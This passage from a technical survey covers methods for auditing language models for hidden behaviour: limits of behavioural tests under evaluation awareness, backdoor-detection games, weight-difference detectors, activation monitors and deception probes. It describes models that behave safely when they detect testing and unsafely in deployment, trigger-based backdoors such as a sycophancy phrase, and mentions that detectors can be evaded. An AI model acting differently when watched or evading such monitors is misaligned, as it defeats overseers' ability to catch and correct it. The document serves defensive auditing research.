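The proof starts from the probability of a test transcript, which is the product of the probabilities of the auditor's messages and the model's responses, averaged over the possible signals. The auditor's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and by assumption so are the model's. Every transcript is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, and any score the auditor computes from the transcripts has the same distribution under both.

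The proof is short because most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the two hypotheses agree on the tested histories, and given that, the result would hold even for models that ignored *Z*. Evaluation awareness is a reason to expect such pairs of hypotheses in practice, and it also explains why running more of the same tests may not help. In the sampling calculation, the chance of missing the condition shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, but if the condition never holds during testing, the chance stays at 100%.

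The same paper illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always surround the bridge, while in deployment they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

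Santos-Grueiro also shows that a language model can have a conditional policy of this kind. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gave one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a different one when they announced deployment. It gave the correct label on every new prompt, but when the researcher reworded the announcements, it did so in only 16% of cases, mostly because it stopped producing either label. The demonstration was meant only to prove that such a model exists, and it does. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one, since the researcher trained the switch deliberately and the labels have nothing to do with values.

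Behavioural tests remain useful despite the theorem. They can find violations, and one violation rules out every hypothesis on which the model never commits it. With enough coverage, they can also bound how often the model misbehaves within the tested domain. Two hypotheses that fit the test results equally well need not be equally likely, but an auditor needs evidence from outside the tests, such as knowledge of how the developers trained the model, to favour one of them.

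### How much a model can tell about its situation

A corollary in the same paper gives a less pessimistic result. Let *R* be the situation the model is in, either evaluation or deployment, with equal probability. Let *Z* now be everything the model can observe, and let *V* be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of responses. Then

*V* ≤ √(2 *I*(*Z*; *R*)).

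A perfect signal of the model's situation carries about 0.69 units of information. If what the model observes carries only 0.02 units, the probability of any kind of response can differ between situations by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 units, the bound is useless because it allows any difference.

This is closely related to the assumption behind the sampling calculation. If test inputs and deployment inputs have identical distributions, *I*(*Z*; *R*) is zero and the model must behave the same way in both. The corollary extends this to tests that are only nearly realistic. An auditor can therefore make progress by bringing tests closer to real use, even without looking inside the model. This may be difficult because language models can already distinguish many tests from ordinary use.

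In a follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro applies the same idea to a model's internals. How much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment depends on how much information about the situation reaches the internal representations it uses to decide what to do. An auditor therefore has reason to look for that information in the activations, but a probe that fails to find it may be too weak. In some experiments with models resembling the Sleeper Agents, training removed the bad behaviour even though probes could still tell the situations apart.

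Srivastava also proves how many samples are enough to estimate deployment risk with an imperfect probe. The number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in tests, but the samples must come from deployment, which limits the theorem's use to auditors. An auditor who had those samples and could score the model's outputs on them could average the scores instead. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and a probe whose true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by 0.8, the theorem gives about 15,400 samples, while a standard bound for the simple average gives 185 for the same error and confidence.

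### A game for detecting backdoors

An auditor who has a model's weights can examine them as well as the model's answers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study how much this access helps. The models in the game all belong to an agreed class and answer only yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary model *f*.
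2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger *t*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *g* that gives a different answer from *f* on *t*, but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees a complete description of the model. The trigger must be drawn at random in step 2, because if the attacker could choose it, the ordinary and backdoored models could swap roles and the defender could not tell which was which.

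The result depends on how flexible the class of models is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, consider the class of models that output yes for all numbers above some threshold. Depending on the threshold, these models can give either answer to a single number, but none can output yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger, so the class has dimension 1. Classes with a low VC dimension are easier to learn from examples.

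With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost always if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. For larger *ε*, the defender may be able to do no better than guess.

The defender wins by relearning the model. The defender collects the received model's answers on a small random sample of inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the model's actual answer. A backdoor that affects few inputs will usually be missing from the sample, so the prediction will match the answer the ordinary model would have given. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

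In this game a rarer backdoor is easier to catch, unlike in random testing. A model with a very rare exception is unusual in its class, and relearning removes the exception. But the defender has this advantage only when holding the suspicious input, so the game describes someone monitoring a model in use better than an auditor who has only the weights and no idea what the trigger might be. The guarantee is also weak for large models, because VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee probably covers only extremely rare triggers.

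Relearning can take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class of models has a fast defence, and that some classes that are not efficiently learnable have one too. A defence for decision trees, for example, can work without learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to an input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the tree needs a long series of checks to single out the very few inputs affected by an exception. The defender can count the checks the tree made on the suspicious input, without running the tree on any other input.

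The researchers call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the model reached its answer. Backdoors interest them as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest it is in training. They doubt that relearning would be a satisfying defence, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could identify the part of the computation that detects that training is over.

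The analogy is imperfect. The game requires a random trigger, and nothing guarantees that a deceptive system's trigger would be random, which could make detection harder than in the game. But a developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game does not receive and which could make detection easier.

### Cryptographic limits and the reply to them

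*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show that a model can contain backdoors that nobody can find efficiently, even with its full weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this result to a class of deep networks.

This rules out a general method that would certify any file of weights as free of backdoors, but it doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, replies that these results assume an adversary who constructs the weights, whereas many realistic attackers can only add bad examples to the training data. For that case, Khilar cites Kaneko (2026), who argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can reconstruct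 whatever an attacker can install through such examples.

Kaneko's argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The attacker labels examples according to this rule and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the bad response to new triggers and not to other inputs. The model therefore classifies triggers, so the training procedure has learned the rule. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples from the same source could run the procedure again and learn the rule equally well. So an attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

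Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the argument. Kaneko's inputs were sequences of sixteen numbers. When the rule depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

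Kaneko's paper supports a narrower conclusion than Khilar's summary suggests. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which, as Kaneko says, having the weights doesn't by itself provide. The central proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights, because the defender repeats the training instead. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and claims only the first. An auditor who has the model can already check any given input by running it, but it is hard to know which inputs to check.

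Khilar's description of the attacker also needs a small correction, because in some of the cryptographic results the attacker only has to control the random numbers used in training, not write the weights directly. Kaneko more carefully distinguishes attacks that work only through the labels on training examples from all other attacks.

One of Kaneko's experiments does start without labelled triggers. An existing search method generated likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses served as the labels. Each trigger consisted of up to ten pieces of text that all had to appear together. With one or two pieces, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight pieces, about three times as many. With ten pieces, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. These results are encouraging, but Kaneko supplied the particular bad response that the search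 tried to produce. An auditor looking for unknown values usually has neither a set of triggers nor a known bad response to search for. Khilar's detector, which picks out trigger words from the weights of small fine-tuned models, needs neither, so its success is evidence that detection can work without them, which Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee.

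## Experiments that look for hidden behaviour in the weights

Khilar's detector and most others like it start with the weight difference, Δ*W*, which the auditor computes separately for each weight matrix. If a matrix receives a vector *a* while the model runs, fine-tuning has changed its output by Δ*W* *a*.

### Taking a weight difference apart

A single Δ*W* can contain millions of numbers, so an auditor needs some way to break it into parts. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

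Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, *v* is the input pattern that the piece reads, *u* is the direction that it writes, and *σ* is its strength. The vectors *u* and *v* have length 1, and the pieces come in order of strength. When a vector *a* arrives, each piece measures how much of *v* is in *a*, multiplies this by *σ*, and adds that much of *u* to the output:

Δ*W* *a* = *σ*₁(*v*₁·*a*)*u*₁ + *σ*₂(*v*₂·*a*)*u*₂ + …

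Suppose the matrix is two by two, and the difference consists of one piece with *σ* = 3, *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 1). Δ*W* then has a 3 in the bottom-left corner and zeros elsewhere. For the input (2, 0), *v*·*a* is 2, so fine-tuning adds 3 × 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 6) to the output. For the input (0, 2), *v*·*a* is 0, so fine-tuning adds nothing. The 3 is in the file in both cases, but it changes the output only when *v*·*a* is not zero.

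Vectors in a real model have hundreds or thousands of entries, and hardly any input is exactly perpendicular to *v*, so a piece that implements part of a backdoor usually adds a little to most outputs and a lot to a few.

A backdoor also shares its matrices with whatever else the model learned during fine-tuning. Suppose the example has a second piece with *σ* = 5, *v* = (0, 1) and *u* = (1, 0), which helps with the ordinary task. The decomposition lists this piece first because its *σ* is larger, but the numbers don't show that the weaker piece is a backdoor. In real models, the pieces may not correspond to separate behaviours, so an auditor needs more evidence to tell which parts of a difference matter.

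### Classifiers trained on weights

An auditor can get further evidence from a collection of models already known to be clean or poisoned. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI that produced many such collections. Research teams built detectors, and a public leaderboard showed how well each detector did on models the teams had not seen.

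*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one of the simplest detectors to do well. The method treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers, subtracts the weights of a reference model, and keeps only the thousand or so weights that best separate clean models from poisoned ones. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to tell the two groups apart.

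*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear classifier's scores as AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The classifier scored 0.99 on a set of image classifiers and 0.97 on models that answer questions about a text. It scored 0.96 on one set of object detectors but only 0.52 on a later set, where the best rival method scored 0.93. It is hard to predict how well the classifier will do on a new set of models.

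Models trained from different random starting points may use different units for the same job, so a classifier that compares weights by position may compare unrelated weights. Sorting the weights within each matrix removes this problem, and it raised the classifier's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers. But sorting also discards positional information, which is useful when the models share a starting point. On one group of image classifiers with a shared starting point, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

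Fine-tuned language models usually share a starting point. Many people fine-tune them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter is a low-rank change to each weight matrix it modifies, often of rank 16. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that people often install them after no more than a quick check.

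Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to screen adapters without running them. They looked at one layer, and within it at the four matrices of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. For each matrix they computed five statistics:

- the strength of the strongest piece
- the overall size of the difference
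- the strongest piece's share of the total strength (75% if the strengths are 3 and 1)
- how evenly the strength is spread over the pieces
- how far the individual numbers depart from a bell curve toward a sharp peak and extreme values

They expected backdoors to be concentrated in a few strong pieces, because a rule such as "write HACKED whenever 'cf' appears" is simple enough for a few pieces to implement.

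The researchers fed the 20 numbers from each adapter into a logistic regression. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 more of each. It made no mistakes on any family.

This result is impressive but weaker than "100% accuracy" sounds. If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 6%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean behavioural tests. On a hub with 100,000 adapters, that would be 6,000 false alarms. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the experiment does not show how the classifier would handle a new kind of backdoor. Each model family also needed its own classifier, and the most informative statistic was concentration for Qwen and the shape of the distribution for Llama.

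Lelle found a different signature in adapters that turned a language model into a filter for labelling prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another AI system. The poisoned adapters made the filter label any prompt harmless if it cited a particular technical standard. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, the most useful statistic was how much the size of the change varied across the 196 adapted matrices. This variation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones (AUC 1.000). Measures of concentration did little better than chance.

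One study found concentration informative and size fairly uninformative, while the other found nearly the opposite. Both findings may hold for the adapters each study tested. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues drew their clean ones from eight datasets that included arithmetic and code. An auditor can't yet rely on any particular statistic to identify a backdoor.

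Lelle then repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, using 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC of the best statistic fell from 1.000 to about 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70. The backdoors worked at least as well as before, and a behavioural test on a smaller sample of the adapters still detected them.

The random seed explains much of the drop. The seed determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two clean adapters trained on the same data differ slightly. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. In the larger model, an unusual value was therefore more likely to come from the seed than from a backdoor.

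On a third model, with 1 billion weights and from another family, the statistic that had worked best fell to 0.56, while several others reached 1.000. That comparison involved only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics, so the scores of 1.000 are weak evidence of recovery.

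Two model sizes from one family are also weak evidence for a general law. But Reese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the whole TrojAI programme. They report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models for which the auditor has a reference set, but becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour, needs far more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models grew.

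Even when a classifier works, it gives the auditor a score without an explanation, so the owner of a flagged model can reasonably ask what is supposed to be wrong with it.

### Naming a trigger word without running the suspect

Khilar tries to answer that question by finding part of the trigger. The test models were small language models that Khilar fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. Users in the training data often suggested an answer, and the model learned to give the correct one regardless, except when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", where it learned to agree with the user. After training, the model followed the user's wrong suggestion essentially every time the phrase was present, and answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly.

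This backdoor is closer to a value than most backdoors in the field. Ordinary assistants show sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to varying degrees.

The method works as follows.

1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. Do this for the matrices in the early layers that read from the residual stream.
2. Find the vector *x* that each token in the vocabulary presents to each of those layers. Khilar obtained these by running the trusted base model on every token after short neutral openings such as "In the year", then averaging. The suspect model never runs.
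3. Multiply each token's vector by Δ*W* and measure the length of the result, averaging over the matrices in each group. This gives a raw score *s* for the token.
4. Compare the raw score with the scores that the same token gets when clean fine-tuned models take the suspect's place.
5. Take each token's best result across the layers, discard punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and report the token that comes first.

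The raw score in the third step follows directly from the decomposition. Because the directions *u* are perpendicular to one another, the length of Δ*W* *x* is

√(*σ*₁²(*v*₁·*x*)² + *σ*₂²(*v*₂·*x*)² + …).

In the two-by-two example with a single piece, a token whose vector is (2, 0) scores 6 and one whose vector is (0, 2) scores 0. A high score means fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

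Raw scores are nearly useless by themselves. Khilar took two unrelated clean models and found that their scores for the whole vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the score measures comes from the base model. The fourth step corrects for this. If *μ* is a token's average score among the clean models and *d* is the standard deviation, the corrected score is

*z* = (*s* − *μ*)/*d*.

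Suppose "city" scores 10 in the suspect model, while clean models average 9 with a standard deviation of 2. Its *z* is then 0.5. If "ledger" scores 4, while clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its *z* is 6, so it ranks above "city" despite its lower score. Khilar tried the method both with and without this correction in three cases, and it found a trigger token in all three with the correction and in none without it.

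The model's tokenizer splits the real trigger into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor with that result could try phrases containing the word and would probably discover the sycophancy quickly.

Khilar wrote down the scoring rule before creating the phrases used in the main test. The method then identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, 8 based on SmolLM2-360M and 6 on GPT-2-medium. The models were trained separately but shared only six different phrases. The result was the same in six more cases with a third base model, but Khilar left these out of the count because that model had learned the capital-cities task poorly.

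The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the model was meant to stay honest. The decoys make the test harder, but they share words with the trigger. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in several prefixes, while "tally" and "Basalt" each occur in only one, so the method may partly be detecting how often the model saw a word. During development, Khilar also tried a reference model that had seen the prefixes. With that reference, the method found a trigger token in four of six cases and a decoy's token in the other two. Word frequency may therefore explain some of the perfect score, but probably not all of it.

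An auditor can also use these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor, by flagging any model whose top score exceeds the highest score among clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling every difference to a typical size removed both false alarms. This correction is important because an auditor often won't know how a suspect model was trained.

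### A trace of the backdoor and its mechanism

To test whether the weights that reveal the trigger also implement the backdoor, Khilar set every scanned weight back to its value in the base model. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The method therefore finds a correlate of the backdoor, not its mechanism. Fine-tuning changed the early layers, but the model could produce the behaviour without those changes. In further tests, Khilar found that no block of four layers was necessary for the behaviour, although resetting enough layers from the bottom up removed it. The changes can also remain after the behaviour is gone. The method still ranked a trigger token first in one model that had lost its backdoor in later training.

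Lelle found a related mismatch in poisoned adapters, where the matrices whose weights had grown most were not the ones that mattered most to the backdoor. Lelle ran a poisoned model on prompts containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix with those from a clean model. Replacing the outputs of the type that had grown most reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 10% at best, while replacing those of a type that had grown less reduced it to 3%. The experiment compared only one clean adapter with one poisoned one, but it is a reason not to assume that the largest change is the cause.

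A correlate is still useful to an auditor as evidence of a behaviour, even though removing the correlate doesn't remove the behaviour. Once the auditor has a candidate word, running the model will show whether the word has any effect. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered word from prompts reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. But an auditor can't declare a model safe after editing the suspicious weights, or conclude from an unusual score alone that the behaviour is still there.

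The method also recovers only part of the disposition, the condition under which the model behaves differently. An auditor who reads "ledger" still doesn't know that the word makes the model sycophantic. To learn that from the weights, the auditor would have to read the directions *u* that the change writes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did something similar when they translated the strongest output direction of one matrix into tokens and looked for words like "HACKED". Such words tended to rank higher in poisoned adapters. But an auditor searching for an unknown value wouldn't know which word to look for, as these researchers did.

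### Taking directions from the weights and watching for them

By running the model, an auditor can see when a change in its weights matters. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the strongest output directions from the weight difference, then checks whether the model's activations align with any of them as it handles each request. The method thus uses a standing target, the weights, to determine what to look for in an occurrent one, the activations.

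In the two-by-two example, suppose that the matrix gave the output (4, 0) for the input (2, 0) before fine-tuning and gives (4, 6) afterwards. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors line up, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The output's similarity to *u* = (0, 1) was 0 before fine-tuning and is about 0.83 afterwards. If ordinary inputs give values near 0, a monitor would flag 0.83 immediately.

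In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. The monitor records the lowest and highest similarity to each direction among the tokens processed so far. If any token in a new conversation falls outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include that token.

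Taking 20 directions instead of one or two is sensible. In one backdoored model that the researchers examined closely, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

The design also limits false alarms. If *n* ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum for a given direction is 1/*n*, and the same is true for a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. The real rate can be much lower because directions often reach their extremes together.

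The researchers tested the monitor on models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They measured false alarms on ordinary chatbot conversations and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| How the backdoor entered the model | Flagged after reading the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms, conversations | False alarms, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
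| LoRA adapter, a fifth trigger type | 27% | 67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights, 45 models | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Poisoned training on human feedback, 5 models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the adapter with the fifth type of trigger. They think the monitor did badly on that adapter because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. The monitor did much better when they repeated the experiment with other words. Their explanation is plausible and points to a weakness in the method, because a hidden behaviour that depends on a common topic may already look normal when monitoring begins.

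False-alarm rates below 1% can also mean a lot of work. On a chatbot with a million conversations a day, ten of them containing the trigger, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day. The rate should fall as the ranges widen. But the ranges also widen after a real case, so later uses of the same trigger may not raise another flag, and somebody therefore has to investigate the first one.

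Besides trigger phrases, the method can detect questions about material that developers have trained a model to forget or suppress. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on three models. The method flagged 91% of conversations for a model meant to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to block harmful content, but only 36% for one meant to forget hazardous biology and computer security.

Unlike Khilar's early-layer trace, at least some of these directions help produce the behaviour. In the example, removing a direction from the activations while the model runs turns (4, 6) back into (4, 0). In the model meant to forget hazardous knowledge, interventions along the directions restored 77% of its original performance on a biology test. Such interventions were much less effective on the Harry Potter model.

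### Open-ended audits of ordinary models

In every experiment so far, somebody had put the behaviour there on purpose and could therefore check for it. Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a more open-ended audit of three widely used chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They passed a million conversations through each model and collected those that lined up most and least with each direction. Another language model then summarised what the conversations for each direction had in common.

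For Qwen, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers then gave all three models 50 prompts for which emoji would be suitable. Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. A tendency to use emoji is a minor value at most, but nobody had planted it for the experiment, and the researchers found signs of it in the weights before a behavioural test confirmed it. An audit for more serious tendencies could work the same way.

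The audit could also miss things. OLMo's training data is public, and between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples the researchers sampled were political, yet no direction for OLMo had a political label. They suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. That is possible, but an auditor would have to test the model to tell whether this was the reason or the method had failed.

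More fundamentally, this kind of audit can find only behaviours that appear somewhere in the million conversations. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor will not make any conversation stand out. The directions come from the weights, but the auditor needs a sample of inputs to interpret them, so the audit has the same coverage problems as behavioural tests.

### Trusted starting points, small models and planted behaviour

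These methods depend heavily on having trusted models to compare with the suspect one. Khilar's method needs the base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of it. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method directly to a model's weights, without subtracting those of a base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Developers normally keep earlier versions of their models, but an outside auditor may not have access to them.

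Even a perfect comparison shows only what changed between two versions. If a model acquired a tendency in the main phase of training, the base model already has it, so subtracting the base model removes it. The auditor could compare the model with an earlier version, but the difference would then contain most of what the model knows, and the tendency would be much harder to find.

The models tested are also small. Khilar's 14 successes were on models with fewer than 0.4 billion weights, and the three chat models in the open-ended audit had 7 or 8 billion. The fall in performance that Lelle measured happened within this range, so the methods may not work on the much larger models behind leading chatbots. They may not all fail in the same way, though, because Lelle's statistics summarise an entire adapter in one number, which a change of seed can easily disturb, while Khilar's method compares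 each token with its own normal range. Nobody has yet tested whether this comparison helps in a large model.

Khilar showed that an attacker who knows how one of these detectors works can evade it. This matters most when a model comes from an untrusted source, and less when a developer is looking for tendencies that arose by accident.

For accidental tendencies, the larger question is how much they resemble planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that some of the TrojAI methods can help to find them. But the planted backdoors in these tests were unusually reliable. To enter the programme's 2024 round for language models, a poisoned model had to respond to its triggers more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 in that round. When evaluators tried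 the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst fell to about chance. Accidental tendencies may well be less regular than any of these backdoors, since nobody selected them for working every time.

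## Experiments that read activations

An auditor can record activations on one input to identify the model's occurrent state, meaning the state it is in at that moment. An auditor can also record activations on thousands of ordinary inputs and treat their average as a fact about the model itself. This second method tries to infer a standing property from many occurrent states, much as a doctor takes several readings to learn a patient's usual blood pressure.

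Averaging suits some standing properties much better than others. Suppose a measurement of the activations varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and training has shifted it by 0.5 on every input. No single reading would look odd, but over 10,000 inputs the standard deviation of the average is only about 0.01, so the shift is unmistakable. Suppose instead that a backdoor shifts the measurement by 50, but only on 1 input in 10,000. The reading on that input is far outside the normal range, but the average moves by only 50/10,000 = 0.005, which the auditor would probably take for noise.

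An auditor could look for extreme readings instead, as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does, but this helps only if the sample includes the rare input.

### Probes for deception

The simplest tool for reading a state on one input is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects activations from two sets of inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as honest and dishonest statements. One common recipe is to average each set and subtract:

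*w* = (average for dishonest) − (average for honest).

The score of a new activation *h* is then *w*·*h*. If the activations for dishonest statements average (3, 1) and those for honest ones average (1, 1), *w* is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.8, 4) scores 5.6, which is closer to the dishonest average's score of 6 than to the honest average's score of 2, so the probe classifies the new statement as dishonest. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages.

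In 2024 Anthropic used this idea on the Sleeper Agents models. The researchers built a probe from the difference in activations between generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They didn't use any examples of the triggers or the bad behaviour. The probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when a model was about to misbehave. The same pairs worked for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for both models that wrote vulnerable code and models that insulted the user.

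The probe needs impressively little knowledge of the backdoor, but it works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it suits monitoring better than an audit with a fixed list of prompts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that it also requires some guess about the behaviour. A question about danger might not produce a useful probe for a model whose hidden habit is flattery.

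Probes of this kind have done worse on deception that researchers did not deliberately induce. They did not generalize to models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human ratings. This is not very surprising, since a model that gives persuasive wrong answers because raters liked them may have no internal state that distinguishes misleading someone from helping them.

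Probes for values are also difficult to train, because training requires labelled examples. Researchers can fairly easily label statements as true or false, but Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about the system's goals, which is what the auditor wants to learn.

### Correlation and intervention

As with the Othello model, an accurate probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses what the probe reads. Activations contain thousands of numbers, so a researcher can find a direction in them that correlates with almost anything.

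To test whether a model uses a direction *w*, researchers change its activations *h* while it runs. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction, giving *h* + *αw*. In ablation, they remove the component of *h* along *w*. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction affects that behaviour.

This only partly answers the objection. Strong steering can push a model into states it never reaches on its own, so its effects may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. The direction may also influence a behaviour without being its usual cause. Any large disturbance can change a model's output just by breaking something, so a good experiment compares the result with those of similar disturbances in unrelated directions.

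### A trace that survives averaging

Averaging over ordinary inputs works well for models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, for instance, and others to give risky financial advice.

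The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, runs the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, it computes

*δ* = *h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)

and averages this over all the samples. The researchers then turn the average difference into words in two ways. One is to insert it into a prompt whose only pattern is that each word repeats, and see which word the model repeats. The other is to steer the fine-tuned model with it while the model answers unrelated questions.

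One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data consisting only of number sequences. Inserting the difference produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee.

To check that they weren't reading too much into such examples, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent that did not know what any model had been trained for. The agent, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models, identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, and in 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify. The agent with activation results earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that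 had only prompts.

The researchers suggest that the trace exists because every example in a narrow training set shares a theme, so a model can improve its predictions a little by keeping that theme active whatever the input. They tested this on three models trained on false facts by replacing the part of the activation along *δ* with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training text less well, and two of them predicted unrelated text better. As a control, the researchers made the same replacement along differences between randomly chosen activations, which had almost no effect in those two models.

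This partly solves the averaging problem. Some standing changes produce a small occurrent effect on every input, like the half-unit shift in the earlier example. Averaging preserves that effect and cancels the variation between inputs. An auditor can then learn what a model's training was about without creating the situation in which the training matters.

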